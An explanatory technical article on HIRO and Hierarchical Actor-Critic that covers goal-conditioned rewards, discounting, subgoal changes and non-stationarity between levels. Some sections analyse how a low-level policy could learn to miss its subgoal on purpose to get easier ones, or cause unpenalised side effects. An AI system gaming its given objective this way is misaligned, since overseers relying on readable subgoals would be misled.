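# Goal-conditioned low-level policies in HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic

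## Two-level agents and policies trained to reach goals

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns to make decisions at more than one timescale. The simplest such agent has two policies. A high-level policy periodically observes the situation and picks a subgoal, such as a position for a robot to move to, and a low-level policy controls the robot's joints to get it there. Two research groups independently developed methods of this kind, HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), in 2017 and 2018. In both, the low-level policy receives reward only for reaching its current subgoal, while the high-level policy learns from success or failure at the whole task.

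An agent that commits to a subgoal for many steps can explore further than one that chooses each small movement separately, and it can trace a good or bad result back to a few large decisions. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), lists these among the main benefits of hierarchy, along with skills that carry over to new tasks. It also notes that any fixed way of dividing up a task can rule out the best solution. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

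### Basic terms

At each time step a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, s, and takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and returns a number, the reward r. For a simulated robot the state might be the angles and velocities of its joints, and the action a set of torques. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, here a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

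R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it arrives in 100 steps and for less than 0.01 if it arrives in 500.

The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent could estimate it by playing every episode to the end and adding up the rewards. Most algorithms use a shortcut, bootstrapping, in which the present estimate of future reward forms part of the training target:

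target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy would choose in s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, the step's reward is −1, and the network's estimate for the next state and action is −4. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.6. If the network's estimate for the present step was −6, training pulls it up toward −4.6. Over many updates, bootstrapping spreads the effect of a distant reward backward through the estimates, one step at a time, so that reward can affect what the policy does now.

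Agents learn from records of the form (s, a, r, s′). Many algorithms store these in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. An on-policy algorithm can't do this because it learns only from experience that the current policy has just produced. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from what an earlier version of the policy did, or from actions with random noise added for exploration, so it usually needs much less interaction with the environment.

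HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) are both off-policy, meaning they can learn from records of what the agent did under earlier policies. They build on deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two networks, a critic that learns the Q-function and an actor that learns to output the actions the critic scores highest. Old records can be reused only if the same action in the same state still leads to the same place. Joint torques meet this condition because the simulator's physics doesn't change, but subgoals don't, because what follows from a subgoal depends on how well the low-level policy has learned to walk. Much of the design of both methods deals with this problem.

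### One policy, many goals

A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and a goal as input, so one network can pursue many goals, whereas an ordinary policy is trained for a single reward function. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) extends value estimation to this setting with a single network V(s, g), which estimates the expected return from state s when the goal is g. In the paper's basic setup, the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal state and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor drops to 0 on arrival, so later rewards don't count toward the return.

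Schaul and colleagues trained a value network on a grid of four connected rooms, using goals in three of the rooms, and tested it on goals in the fourth. The network's values led the agent to the new goals. The test was made easier because the experimenters supplied correct values for training and the squares of the fourth room had already appeared as states during training. Still, it showed that such a network can handle goals it was never trained on. Schaul and colleagues set aside what they called "the thorny issue of where goals come from". In HIRO and HAC, the low-level policy's goals come from another policy that is itself still learning.

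Goal-conditioned training is difficult when the agent rarely reaches its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a toy problem. The state is a string of bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a target string. With more than 40 bits there are over a trillion possible strings, so an agent that starts by acting randomly will almost never receive any reward but −1.

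HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic use relabeling. Before learning from a stored attempt, the algorithm replaces the recorded goal with another, such as the state in which the attempt ended. Suppose an agent starts at the four-bit state 0000 with the goal 0111, and flips the first bit, the third, the third again and then the second. It ends at 1100, so the algorithm can replace 0111 with 1100 as the recorded goal.

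| Step | State reached | Reward with the original goal, 0111 | Reward with the goal changed to 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

The episode fails to reach its original goal, 0111, but it succeeds if the goal is replaced with 1100. The network can then learn from the last row that flipping the second bit of 1000 is the right move when the goal is 1100. Replacing the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. It requires an off-policy algorithm because the agent picked its actions while pursuing a different goal.

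With this addition, a standard Q-learning network solved the puzzle at up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a distant spot and lifting a box into the air. DDPG solved all three almost perfectly with hindsight and none without it. When they replaced the hit-or-miss reward with one based on distance to the goal, both versions failed, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. HAC keeps the hit-or-miss reward but HIRO uses distance, so that experiment doesn't settle which reward to choose.

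### Rewarding obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) described a hierarchy of managers in which each one sets tasks for the sub-manager below and rewards it for carrying them out. (Some later papers call the high-level policy the "manager" and the low-level policy the "worker".) Under the paper's central rule, reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and gets nothing for missing it even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to reach subgoals before the agent has ever reached the overall goal.

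Another rule, information hiding, keeps the manager's own task out of the sub-manager's inputs. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a sub-manager with access to the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But extending that access throughout the hierarchy would leave every sub-manager with a problem as large as the original one. Although their reason was computational and not to keep parts of the agent in check, the rule produces a component with neither the information nor the incentive to pursue the larger task.

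The feudal agent was tested in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which was divided into quarters, then each quarter into quarters again, and so on. It was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many low-level moves carried out no order from above, but much faster later. The same happened after the goal was moved. A manager updated its estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered, which was an early way to keep a low level's failures from distorting a high level's estimates. The agent also learned moves that the current goal didn't require, such as crossing efficiently into an irrelevant quarter of the maze, which is useful only if the task changes.

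The lower level of an agent can also learn from the task reward itself. Much of this work uses options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and a set of states in which the agent may start it. In one of their examples, opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option ends when the door is open, and the agent can start it only where there is a door. This definition doesn't specify what reward an option's policy learns from. Sutton and colleagues proposed subgoals as a way to improve options, while the option-critic architecture of 2017 learns the options and the choice among them together, from task reward alone.

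In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 paper that introduced HIRO, Nachum, Lee and colleagues built versions of option-critic for robot control. In the first version, the bootstrapped target for an option's policy includes the value of the option that follows it. The policy is therefore trained to account for the rest of the episode, which a low-level policy under reward hiding is not, at least in principle. None of the versions learned the robot tasks reasonably well, and Nachum and colleagues think the main reason is that it is hard to learn to walk from task reward alone. This is weak evidence against options in general, since it comes from the developers of a rival method and they left the scores out of their results. But their explanation is plausible, because a reward for reaching a place gives little useful guidance to a robot that can't yet walk.

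### HIRO and HAC

In HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction), the high-level policy sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, c, and learns from the task reward collected over those steps. The subgoal is a desired change in the robot's position, orientation and limb angles, and the low-level policy earns more reward the closer it brings the robot to that change. An earlier method, FeUdal Networks, expressed goals in a representation that the agent had to learn during training. Nachum and colleagues used the raw state instead, which gives the low-level policy a usable training signal even before the agent makes progress on the task. The off-policy correction is a form of relabeling. Before the high-level policy learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the subgoal in it with one that better fits how the low-level policy behaves now.

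Levy, Platt and colleagues introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017, final version 2019). HAC allows more than two levels, and they tested it with up to three. Every level is a goal-conditioned policy. The top level receives the task's goal, each level above the lowest passes a subgoal to the one below, and the lowest outputs the joint torques. A subgoal stays in force until the agent reaches it or the level below has taken H actions. H was 10 for the three-level robots and generally between 20 and 30 for the two-level ones. The top level is also trained to reach a goal state, whereas HIRO's high-level policy can learn from any reward the environment provides. HAC applies hindsight replay at every level and also uses hindsight to train each higher level as if the one below already carried out its subgoals perfectly. In their tests,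 three levels did better than two on every task, and two did better than a single policy.

### The ant tasks

Much of the evidence about HIRO and the later methods compared with it comes from four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. Nachum and colleagues report the scores below for the best policy within 10 million steps of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | What the ant has to do | HIRO's score |
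|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect apples (+1 each) and avoid bombs (−1 each), scattered at random | 3.02 average reward |
| Maze | Walk round a ⊃-shaped corridor to its far end | 99% success |
| Push | Go left around a movable block, push it aside to the right, then walk through the gap | 92% success |
| Fall | Push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it | 66% success |

Episodes last 500 steps, but in Gather an episode ends early if the ant falls. In the other three tasks, the ant succeeds if it is within 5 units of the target on the last step. A policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on these tasks.

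In Maze, Push and Fall, the task reward at each step is the negative of the straight-line distance to the target, which misleads a short-sighted agent. In Maze, the ant starts at (0, 0) and the test target is 16 units away at (0, 16), behind a wall. The corridor first leads to (16, 0), where the distance is about 22.6, so the rewards get worse for the first third of the route before they begin to improve. In Push, an ant that heads straight for the target pushes the block into the gap that the ant needs to pass through.

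The HAC paper tests the ant on different tasks, reaching a target position and moving between four rooms, so the scores in the two original papers can't be compared directly. Levy and colleagues did run HIRO on three of their tasks, one of them with the ant, and HAC performed much better. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Level Synchronization* (Kim, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) still uses HIRO as a baseline, and its ant tasks include two of HIRO's, clearing away a block and building a bridge with one.

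In Push, HIRO computes the low-level policy's reward from the position of the ant's body and limbs, not from the block or the target. Yet the trained agent moves the block, because the high-level policy has learned which sequence of positions will shift it. The low-level policy is bounded in its objective, meaning that training doesn't reward it for anything beyond its current subgoal. But the high-level policy learns from the whole 500-step task, and it chooses the low-level policy's subgoals and so determines much of the experience on which that policy trains.

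This matters for oversight as well as performance. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy could give people a readable interface to an agent's decisions, since a person can follow and correct "reach the stairs" far more easily than a stream of joint forces. A readable subgoal is a good guide to behavior only if the low-level policy does what the subgoal describes and little else. It is unclear whether a low-level policy with a short, narrow objective stays narrow inside a system that trains on a long-horizon objective.

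## What the goal-reaching reward covers and how far ahead it looks

HIRO and HAC both reward the low-level policy only for reaching its subgoal. HIRO penalizes the distance that remains after every step, while HAC gives a fixed penalty for each step until the agent reaches the subgoal, after which rewards no longer count. These choices, together with the discount factor, determine whether the low-level policy's return depends on anything beyond its current subgoal.

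### HIRO's reward for getting close

A HIRO subgoal, written gₜ, is a desired change of state, so at step t the low-level policy aims for the state sₜ + gₜ. If its action takes the robot to sₜ₊₁, its reward is

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The reward is 0 for a perfect hit and negative otherwise.

Because the subgoal is relative to the robot's present state, it has to change as the robot moves. Between the high-level policy's decisions, Nachum and colleagues update it with a fixed rule:

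h(sₜ, gₜ, sₜ₊₁) = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

Suppose the ant is at (2, 3) and the subgoal is (4, 0), a move of 4 units along the first axis, so the target point is (6, 3). If one step takes the ant to (2.5, 3.2), the updated subgoal is (3.5, −0.2), which still points to (6, 3). The reward for the step is minus the length of the updated subgoal, or about −3.51.

The high-level policy sets a target state to be reached by the end of the subgoal period, c steps later, but the reward penalizes distance from the target at every step. An ant that reaches the target early and stays there therefore gets more reward than one that arrives just in time.

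In the ant tasks, a single unweighted distance combines position, orientation and joint angles, and excludes velocities. The high-level policy can set a goal that shifts the ant by up to 10 units along each horizontal axis but changes each orientation reading by at most 1, so location dominates the distance when the ant is far from its target point. If the ant is 5 units away and its orientation is off by 0.5, the total distance is about 5.02. Correcting the orientation completely would improve the reward by only about 0.02.

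### HAC's reward for arriving

In HAC a subgoal is a target state, not a change of state. Levy and colleagues gave the low-level policy this reward, and changed the discount factor along with it:

| After the action | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has reached the subgoal | 0 | 0 |
| The agent has not reached the subgoal | −1 | γ |

As in Schaul and colleagues' setup, what happens after the agent reaches its goal does not affect the value of the action that got it there. The agent has reached the goal when it is within a tolerance that Levy and colleagues set by hand for each task.

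An agent that needs n steps to reach its goal receives −1 on every step but the last. With γ close to 1, its return is about −(n − 1), so a four-step route is worth about −3 and a ten-step route about −9. The agent therefore maximizes its return by taking the shortest route.

HAC also limits the critic's output to between −H and 0, where H is the maximum number of steps a subgoal lasts. At γ = 0.99, a policy that never reaches its goal would have a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, but with H = 10, the critic's output can't go below −10. Levy and colleagues believe this helps because the critic no longer has to learn precise values for the many cases where the agent is far from its goal. However, the critic also gives nearly the same value to a subgoal 20 steps away as to one 60 steps away, since both returns are below −10.

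An attempt also ends early if the agent reaches a goal set at a higher level. The low-level policy still receives a reward of −1 for that step unless the agent has also reached the current subgoal, as Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding requires.

### Three senses of "bounded"

A low-level policy might be bounded because it receives no task reward, because it looks only a short way ahead, or because it can affect only a small part of its surroundings. A policy can have one of these limits without the others. For example, a robot rewarded only for keeping a door shut for a year has no larger task, but planning months ahead would help it, and its reward doesn't penalize nailing the door to the frame.

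Neither method uses the task reward to train the low-level policy. HIRO's reward formula has no term for apples collected or distance to the end of the maze, and HAC's depends only on the subgoal. The released HIRO code also comes close to Dayan and Hinton's information hiding. Nachum, who maintains the code, explains in the README that the high-level policy receives the task's target location as its goal, while the low-level policy acts on the subgoal it is given.

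Even without the task reward, the low-level policy may learn from more than closeness to its subgoal. *SHIRO* (Watanabe, Strong and Eldar, 2022) kept HIRO's distance reward, but some versions added a bonus for randomness in the low-level policy's actions to encourage exploration. A larger bonus made the low-level critic overestimate values and made the result of a subgoal less predictable for the high-level policy. The best results came from adding the bonus to the high level.

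### How much of the return falls within the subgoal period

HIRO uses a discount factor of 0.99 for both policies. The subgoal period in the standard ant experiments is 10 steps, which is one second of simulated time. At this discount the weights on present and future rewards (1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on) add up to 100 over an endless future, and the first ten add up to about 9.56. The share that falls within one subgoal period is

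1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

Even at the start of a period, only about 9.6% of the weight falls on the steps when the subgoal is in effect. That share shrinks to 1% by the last step and averages about 5.3% over the ten steps. The first 69 steps carry half the weight. The 500-step limit on episodes hardly changes these figures except near the end of an episode.

Even a discount factor as low as 0.9 would leave 35% of the weight on rewards beyond the first ten steps. Reducing that share to 10% would require a discount factor of about 0.79.

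HIRO's low-level policy receives no task reward, but its horizon is not simply short. Whether later subgoals affect the return it is trained to maximize depends on which subgoal the training target uses to value the steps after the current subgoal's period ends.

### When the subgoal changes

For a goal-conditioned critic, the bootstrapped target also includes the subgoal at the next step:

target = r + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁, a′)

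On nine steps out of ten, gₜ₊₁ is the old subgoal adjusted by the update rule h, so it still refers to the same point. On the tenth, the high-level policy picks a new subgoal. The designer can use either the new subgoal or the old one carried forward in the training target, and the two choices can train the low-level policy to do opposite things.

Suppose that on the last step of a period, action A lands exactly on the subgoal and earns 0. From the resulting state, the high-level policy will set a distant subgoal that the critic values at −20. Action B misses by 1 unit and earns −1, but it leads to a state where the next subgoal is an easier one that the critic values at −5.

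| Training target | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the new subgoal | 0 + 0.99 × (−20) = −19.8 | −1 + 0.99 × (−5) = −5.95 | B |
| Carries the old subgoal forward | 0, if the ant can hold its position | −1 at best | A |

When the target uses the new subgoal, the low-level policy learns to miss its current subgoal in order to get an easier one. It needs no information about the task to learn this. The high-level policy chooses subgoals based on the state it observes, so some states regularly lead to easier subgoals, and the critic learns to score those states more highly. If the high-level policy usually set subgoals a short distance away when the ant was near a wall, the low-level policy would get more reward by finishing each period near a wall.

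Straying usually loses more reward than the table suggests, because a robot can't end up somewhere quite different by straying for a single step. If it strays for the whole period and stays 1 unit farther from the subgoal than it needed to, it loses about 9.6 in discounted reward. It still gains 15 from the next subgoal, which is worth 15 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 13.6, at the start of the period. Straying still increases the total discounted reward, but it would stop doing so if the extra distance reached about 1.4 units.

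This incentive favors easy subgoals, not success at the task. It could even work against the task if the agent makes little progress in the states that bring easy subgoals. The low-level replay buffer holds 200,000 steps, or 400 full episodes, so many of the "next" subgoals in it come from earlier versions of the high-level policy. The low-level policy would therefore learn to seek out states that used to lead to easy subgoals.

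Including rewards from after the end of the period can also help. In Maze, Push and Fall, the episode continues after the ant falls over, and an ant on its back will do badly on the next subgoal. A target that includes the next subgoal encourages the low-level policy to arrive on its feet, even when orientation counts for little in the current reward.

### A long horizon with only one subgoal

Carrying the old subgoal forward means the low-level policy isn't trained to earn reward on the next one, but it doesn't shorten the horizon. The low-level policy trains as if its current subgoal would last indefinitely, even though the high-level policy will replace it within a second.

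This can change which movement the policy learns. For example, a fast gait might keep the ant 2 units from the target for ten steps and then leave it permanently 1 unit away, while a slower gait might keep it 3 units away for ten steps and then stop on the target.

| Period counted | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|
| The ten steps of the subgoal period | −19.1 | −28.7 |
| The whole discounted future, with the subgoal unchanged | −109.6 | −28.7 |

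The fast gait is better within the subgoal period, but training on the longer horizon favors the slow gait because of accuracy that would appear only after the subgoal expires. The policy's objective is limited to reaching one target point, but it extends beyond the ten steps the policy has to reach it.

A designer could limit the low-level policy's horizon to one period by treating the end of each period as the end of an episode and leaving out the estimate of future reward on the last step. The policy would then need to know how many steps remained. Each remaining step can add a penalty, so a position away from the target is worth less with nine steps to go than with one. The policy would also have no reason to avoid lunging at the target and falling over on the tenth step.

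HAC's rule resembles carrying the old subgoal forward, except that rewards stop counting once the agent reaches that subgoal. Each low-level record contains a single goal, which the critic uses for both the current state and the next one. If the agent runs out of steps, the target still values the next state by how close it is to the old subgoal. If the agent reaches the subgoal, the target is 0. In the earlier example, action A would score 0 and action B at most −1, regardless of how hard the next subgoal was.

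HAC's low-level policy also takes only the state and the goal as inputs, not the number of steps left. It learns the shortest route to the subgoal whether or not it has time to finish. This makes its objective easier to describe than HIRO's, though it too can extend past the point where the high-level policy chooses a new subgoal.

### Which target HIRO uses

The original HIRO paper is ambiguous on this point. It defines gₜ₊₁ at the end of a period as the high-level policy's new subgoal, and its training equation uses gₜ₊₁. But the stored record it describes for the low-level policy contains h(sₜ, gₜ, sₜ₊₁), the old subgoal carried forward, with no exception for the last step.

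The released code in TensorFlow's *research/efficient-hrl/agent.py* (2018) computes the low-level reward before it updates or replaces the subgoal, so it rewards the last action of a period against the subgoal that the policy was pursuing at the time. The estimate of future reward in the training target may still use the new subgoal, depending on what the training script stores as the next subgoal.

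One reimplementation, *hiro pytorch*, uses the new subgoal. Its low-level replay buffer stores the next subgoal separately. When the high-level policy chooses a new subgoal, the buffer records it there, and the critic bootstraps from it with a discount factor of 0.99. Bootstrapping stops only at the end of the episode. Training with this code gives the low-level policy the incentive in the first table, even though its reward function is exactly HIRO's.

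The best evidence about the original comes from Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, whose experiments built on the released HIRO code. They wanted to vary the length of the subgoal period without changing how the low-level policy trained, and they noted that the frequency of new goals in the stored experience could affect what that policy learned. So they replaced the next subgoal in each low-level record with the current one (Appendix C). They would have had little reason to do this if the code already carried the old subgoal forward. Judging from their description, HIRO as released probably bootstraps from new subgoals.

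They report that the change had "a negligible effect on HRL's performance" with otherwise default settings. Their tasks were versions of Maze and Push, plus two others in which the ant had to push a small block to a target. The subgoals specified only horizontal position. They give no separate scores for the comparison.

(There is a small puzzle in the description. If they copied a relative subgoal unchanged, its target point would move along with the ant, like a carrot on a stick. They write that the policy trained as if the goal never changed, which suggests a fixed target point. The high-level policy's next choice drops out of the target either way.)

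This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a bounded low-level policy. On these tasks, at least, designers can remove the policy's incentive to influence the next subgoal with almost no loss in performance. The result also suggests that low-level policies weren't exploiting this incentive heavily, since that would probably have affected the success rate. But success at the whole task is an indirect measure, because a low-level policy could learn to miss some subgoals while the high-level policy adjusted later subgoals to compensate, and the overall score might barely change. A direct test would compare how closely the two versions reach the same subgoals when the experimenters vary the subgoal that follows.

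Nachum and his co-authors later proposed further changes to low-level training, including its discounting, in a paper on learning subgoal representations. The released code omits these changes, and Nachum writes in the README that the omission shouldn't affect performance significantly. Success rates on the ant tasks may be a poor way to detect differences in the low-level policy's horizon.

### Effects that cost nothing

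Neither reward limits what the low-level policy does to parts of the environment that the subgoal doesn't specify. In *hiro pytorch*, the reward function computes distance using only the state coordinates in the subgoal, so the rest of the state doesn't affect the reward for that step.

Suppose two routes in Push bring the ant equally close to its subgoal at every step, but one of them shoves the block into the gap that the ant needs later. The low-level policy gets the same reward for both. If the route that moves the block is slightly shorter, the policy learns to prefer it. Neither level is penalized for the force it uses, either. The ant simulator's standard reward subtracts a penalty for large joint torques, but the code that sets up these tasks replaces that reward with the distance to the task's target.

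HAC allows any state to be a subgoal, so in principle a subgoal could specify the block's position as well as the robot's. The reward would then depend on where the block ends up, but not on damage done along the way, because it is based only on whether the agent has reached the subgoal. The penalty of −1 per step also favors a quick, destructive route over a slow, careful one. In a task like Push, where the agent has to move the block, the high-level policy would need to learn where to put the block as well as where to walk.

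With a longer horizon, some of these effects can change the low-level policy's reward. If the low-level target includes the next subgoal, and a jammed block makes that subgoal harder to reach, the low-level policy loses reward for jamming the block. Carrying the old subgoal forward removes this penalty along with the incentive to seek easy subgoals, so the version with the shorter horizon also has less reason to avoid leaving obstacles behind. Only the high-level policy then loses reward when the ant can't get through the gap.

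## Why a changing low level spoils the high level's experience

The high-level policy's actions are subgoals, and the result of a given subgoal changes as the low-level policy learns. The high level's stored records therefore go out of date, a problem called non-stationarity between levels.

Suppose a robot in cell 0 of a corridor receives the subgoal "cell 6" and has ten steps to reach it. Last week it stumbled and reached only cell 3, whereas today it reaches cell 6. Last week's record was accurate at the time, but it no longer describes what happens when the high-level policy picks that subgoal.

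Old records like this can make the high-level policy choose the wrong subgoal. Suppose it earns 1 for each cell of progress, and the robot has always reached cell 4 when given that subgoal. If 90 of the 100 stored attempts at cell 6 date from last week and earned 3 each, while the other 10 earned 6, the average reward is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3. Ignoring later rewards, a critic trained on these records values cell 6 at 3.3 and cell 4 at 4. The high-level policy therefore chooses cell 4, although cell 6 would now earn 6.

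HIRO's high-level replay buffer holds as many records as its low-level one, but each high-level record covers ten steps, so the buffer spans 2 million steps, or a fifth of the full training run. HIRO trains the low-level policy at every step, so the oldest high-level records were collected with a low-level policy that is 2 million training steps out of date.

### Where the low-level policy enters

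A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write out the high level's transition function for a two-level agent. With a subgoal period of c steps, the probability of getting from state s to state s′ under subgoal g is

P_high(s′ | s, g) = Σ ∏ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) × π_low(aᵢ | sᵢ, g, i)

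The product runs over the c steps of the period, and the sum over every path from s to s′. P is the environment's transition function, which stays the same throughout training. The low-level policy, π_low, appears once for every step, and its last input, i, is the number of steps since the subgoal was set. Any change to π_low can therefore change where the agent ends up when given the same subgoal. The high level's reward can also go out of date, because it is the sum of the task rewards along the path. In Gather, for example, an ant that walks differently may pick up different apples on the way to the same subgoal.

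Levy and colleagues write the transition function of level i as Tᵢ|Πᵢ₋₁, where Πᵢ₋₁ stands for all the policies below that level. In a three-level agent, the top level's transition function depends on both policies beneath it. If the lowest policy learns a better gait, the same subgoal from the middle level leads to a different state, and so does the same subgoal from the top level.

The Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) paper attributes non-stationarity to updates to the lower policies and to exploration noise. Except during occasional test runs, HAC picks 20% of actions completely at random and adds Gaussian noise to the rest. The chance that a ten-step attempt contains no completely random action is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The robot may therefore miss a subgoal that its low-level policy could have reached without the noise.

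Exploration noise of a constant size makes results more scattered but doesn't make them drift over time. If the low-level policy stopped learning, the probabilities of those results would stop changing. But the recorded experience would still come from a robot that acts more clumsily than it does with exploration switched off.

Non-stationarity also makes it hard for the high-level policy to learn why a subgoal did badly. It may have chosen a poor subgoal, or the low-level policy may have failed to reach a good one (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019, *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*).

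### The low level's shifting subgoals

The high-level policy is also part of the low level's environment. Early in training it sets subgoals roughly at random, and later it concentrates on those that earn task reward. Kreidieh and colleagues describe the low-level policy's target as unstable.

Changes in the high-level policy do less damage to the low level's experience than changes in the low-level policy do to the high level's. A record of which torques moved the ant toward a point on its left is still correct after the high-level policy stops choosing that point, but it is less useful because the low-level policy no longer needs to go there.

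In Manenti and Iannelli's equations, the high-level policy affects the low level's transitions only at the step where a new subgoal arrives, which is one transition in ten if the period is ten steps. This is a problem only if the low level's training target includes the value of the new subgoal, as it probably does in HIRO's released code. In that case, the low-level critic has to adjust as the high-level policy's choice of next subgoal changes.

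### Using only fresh data

One remedy is on-policy training, and Nachum and colleagues note that earlier goal-setting methods generally required it. However, the agent then has to collect new data for every update. In the HIRO paper's tests, VIME, an on-policy exploration method without a hierarchy, collected 50,000 steps for each update, and on Gather it took more than 25 million steps to match what HIRO reached in a few million. The two methods differ in other ways, so HIRO's reuse of data may account for only part of that gap.

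Many on-policy algorithms also limit the size of each update. Kreidieh and colleagues measure non-stationarity as the largest change, from one update to the next, in the probabilities of where a subgoal leads. For example, if the robot's chance of reaching cell 6 instead of cell 3 rises from 30% to 40%, the change for that subgoal is 0.1. They prove that small updates to the low-level policy keep this measure small. A standard calculation gives a simple version of the result:

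largest change ≤ √(cε/2)

Here ε caps the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the low-level policy before and after one update. With c = 10 and ε = 0.01, the resulting bound is about 0.22. A hundred updates can still add up to a completely different policy, so limiting the size of each one doesn't make old data safe to reuse.

On-policy training has better theoretical support than off-policy training. Manenti and Iannelli prove that a two-level Q-learning agent converges to the optimal values for both levels if its data come from the current policies and the high level learns ever more slowly relative to the low level. The low-level policy then has time to adapt to each change in the high-level policy. They explain that with off-policy data, their proof method would leave an error that doesn't shrink to zero.

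In a small grid world, the agent consistently earned the same reward as ordinary Q-learning after about 886 episodes, or 266,000 steps. Speeding up the high level made learning faster, but speeding it up too much could keep the agent from finding the best policy. The proof assumes a finite number of states and a separate value for each state and action, so it doesn't cover neural networks that control an ant.

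### Reweighting old data

Importance weighting keeps the old records but gives more weight to those that the current low-level policy would be likely to produce. For each step, the algorithm divides the current policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability of taking it. The weight for the whole record is the product of these ratios:

w = ∏ π_now(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ)

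Estimates from the weighted records are correct on average, but the weights vary widely. Ten ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.11 and ten of 1.25 multiply to 9.3, so a modest difference at each step makes one record count about 87 times as much as another.

The problem is much worse for the ant, because each of its actions sets eight torques, so a ten-step record involves 80 ratios. HIRO's torques range from −30 to 30, and its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is in the same units and every torque in the current policy has shifted by just 0.3, the average squared weight is e^(80 × 0.3²), or about 1,300. Dividing the number of old records by this figure gives a rough estimate of how many fresh records would hold the same information, which for a thousand old records is less than one.

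Nachum and colleagues tried importance weighting and found its variance too high for it to work well. HIRO's relabeling came from the same calculation, since it looks for a subgoal that would bring the weight close to 1.

### Learning from single steps

Importance weighting needs a long product of probability ratios because it treats the whole subgoal period as one decision. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, break the period into single steps. Records of these steps stay valid as the low level changes because the same torques still have the same effect.

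Their method, HTB, estimates the task reward that will follow from a subgoal with t steps left in its period. The target for a recorded step is

- the task reward for that step, plus the value of the next state with the same subgoal and t − 1 steps left, if t is more than 1
- the task reward for that step, plus the discounted value of the high-level policy's next choice of subgoal, if t is 1

HTB estimates the subgoal's current value by evaluating the torques that the current low-level policy would output. This works only if the buffer contains similar torques or the network generalizes well to new ones.

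On Fall, HTB succeeded 32.8% of the time after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own runs of HIRO. Both figures are well below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported for HIRO's best policies, so HTB may have beaten an unusually weak version of HIRO. A more informative test compared HTB with a version without single-step targets. These targets carry only 5% of the weight in training, and the rest goes to longer stretches of experience with HIRO-style relabeling. Removing them lowered success on Fall by about 19 percentage points.

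### Learning both policies from a fixed dataset

Training the two levels separately also removes the problem, and Klissarov and colleagues describe this as the straightforward solution. One way to do it is to freeze a pretrained low-level policy. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) still lists non-stationarity as a core challenge for methods that train the whole hierarchy together.

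Offline methods train on a fixed dataset and collect no new experience. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, first use the data to learn a value function V(s, g), which estimates how close state s is to goal g. They then train both policies from it. For each recorded state, the high-level policy learns to propose the state that the robot actually reached k steps later, with more weight on examples that made more progress toward the goal:

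weight = exp(β [V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)])

The constant β sets how strongly the policy favors the better examples. Suppose the goal is cell 12 and V is minus the distance to it. Two recordings start at cell 0, and after k steps one reaches cell 3 and the other reaches cell 6. With β = 1 the weights are e³ and e⁶, so the second recording counts about 20 times as much. The low-level policy learns from the recorded torques in a similar way, giving more weight to those that brought the robot closer to the state it reached k steps later.

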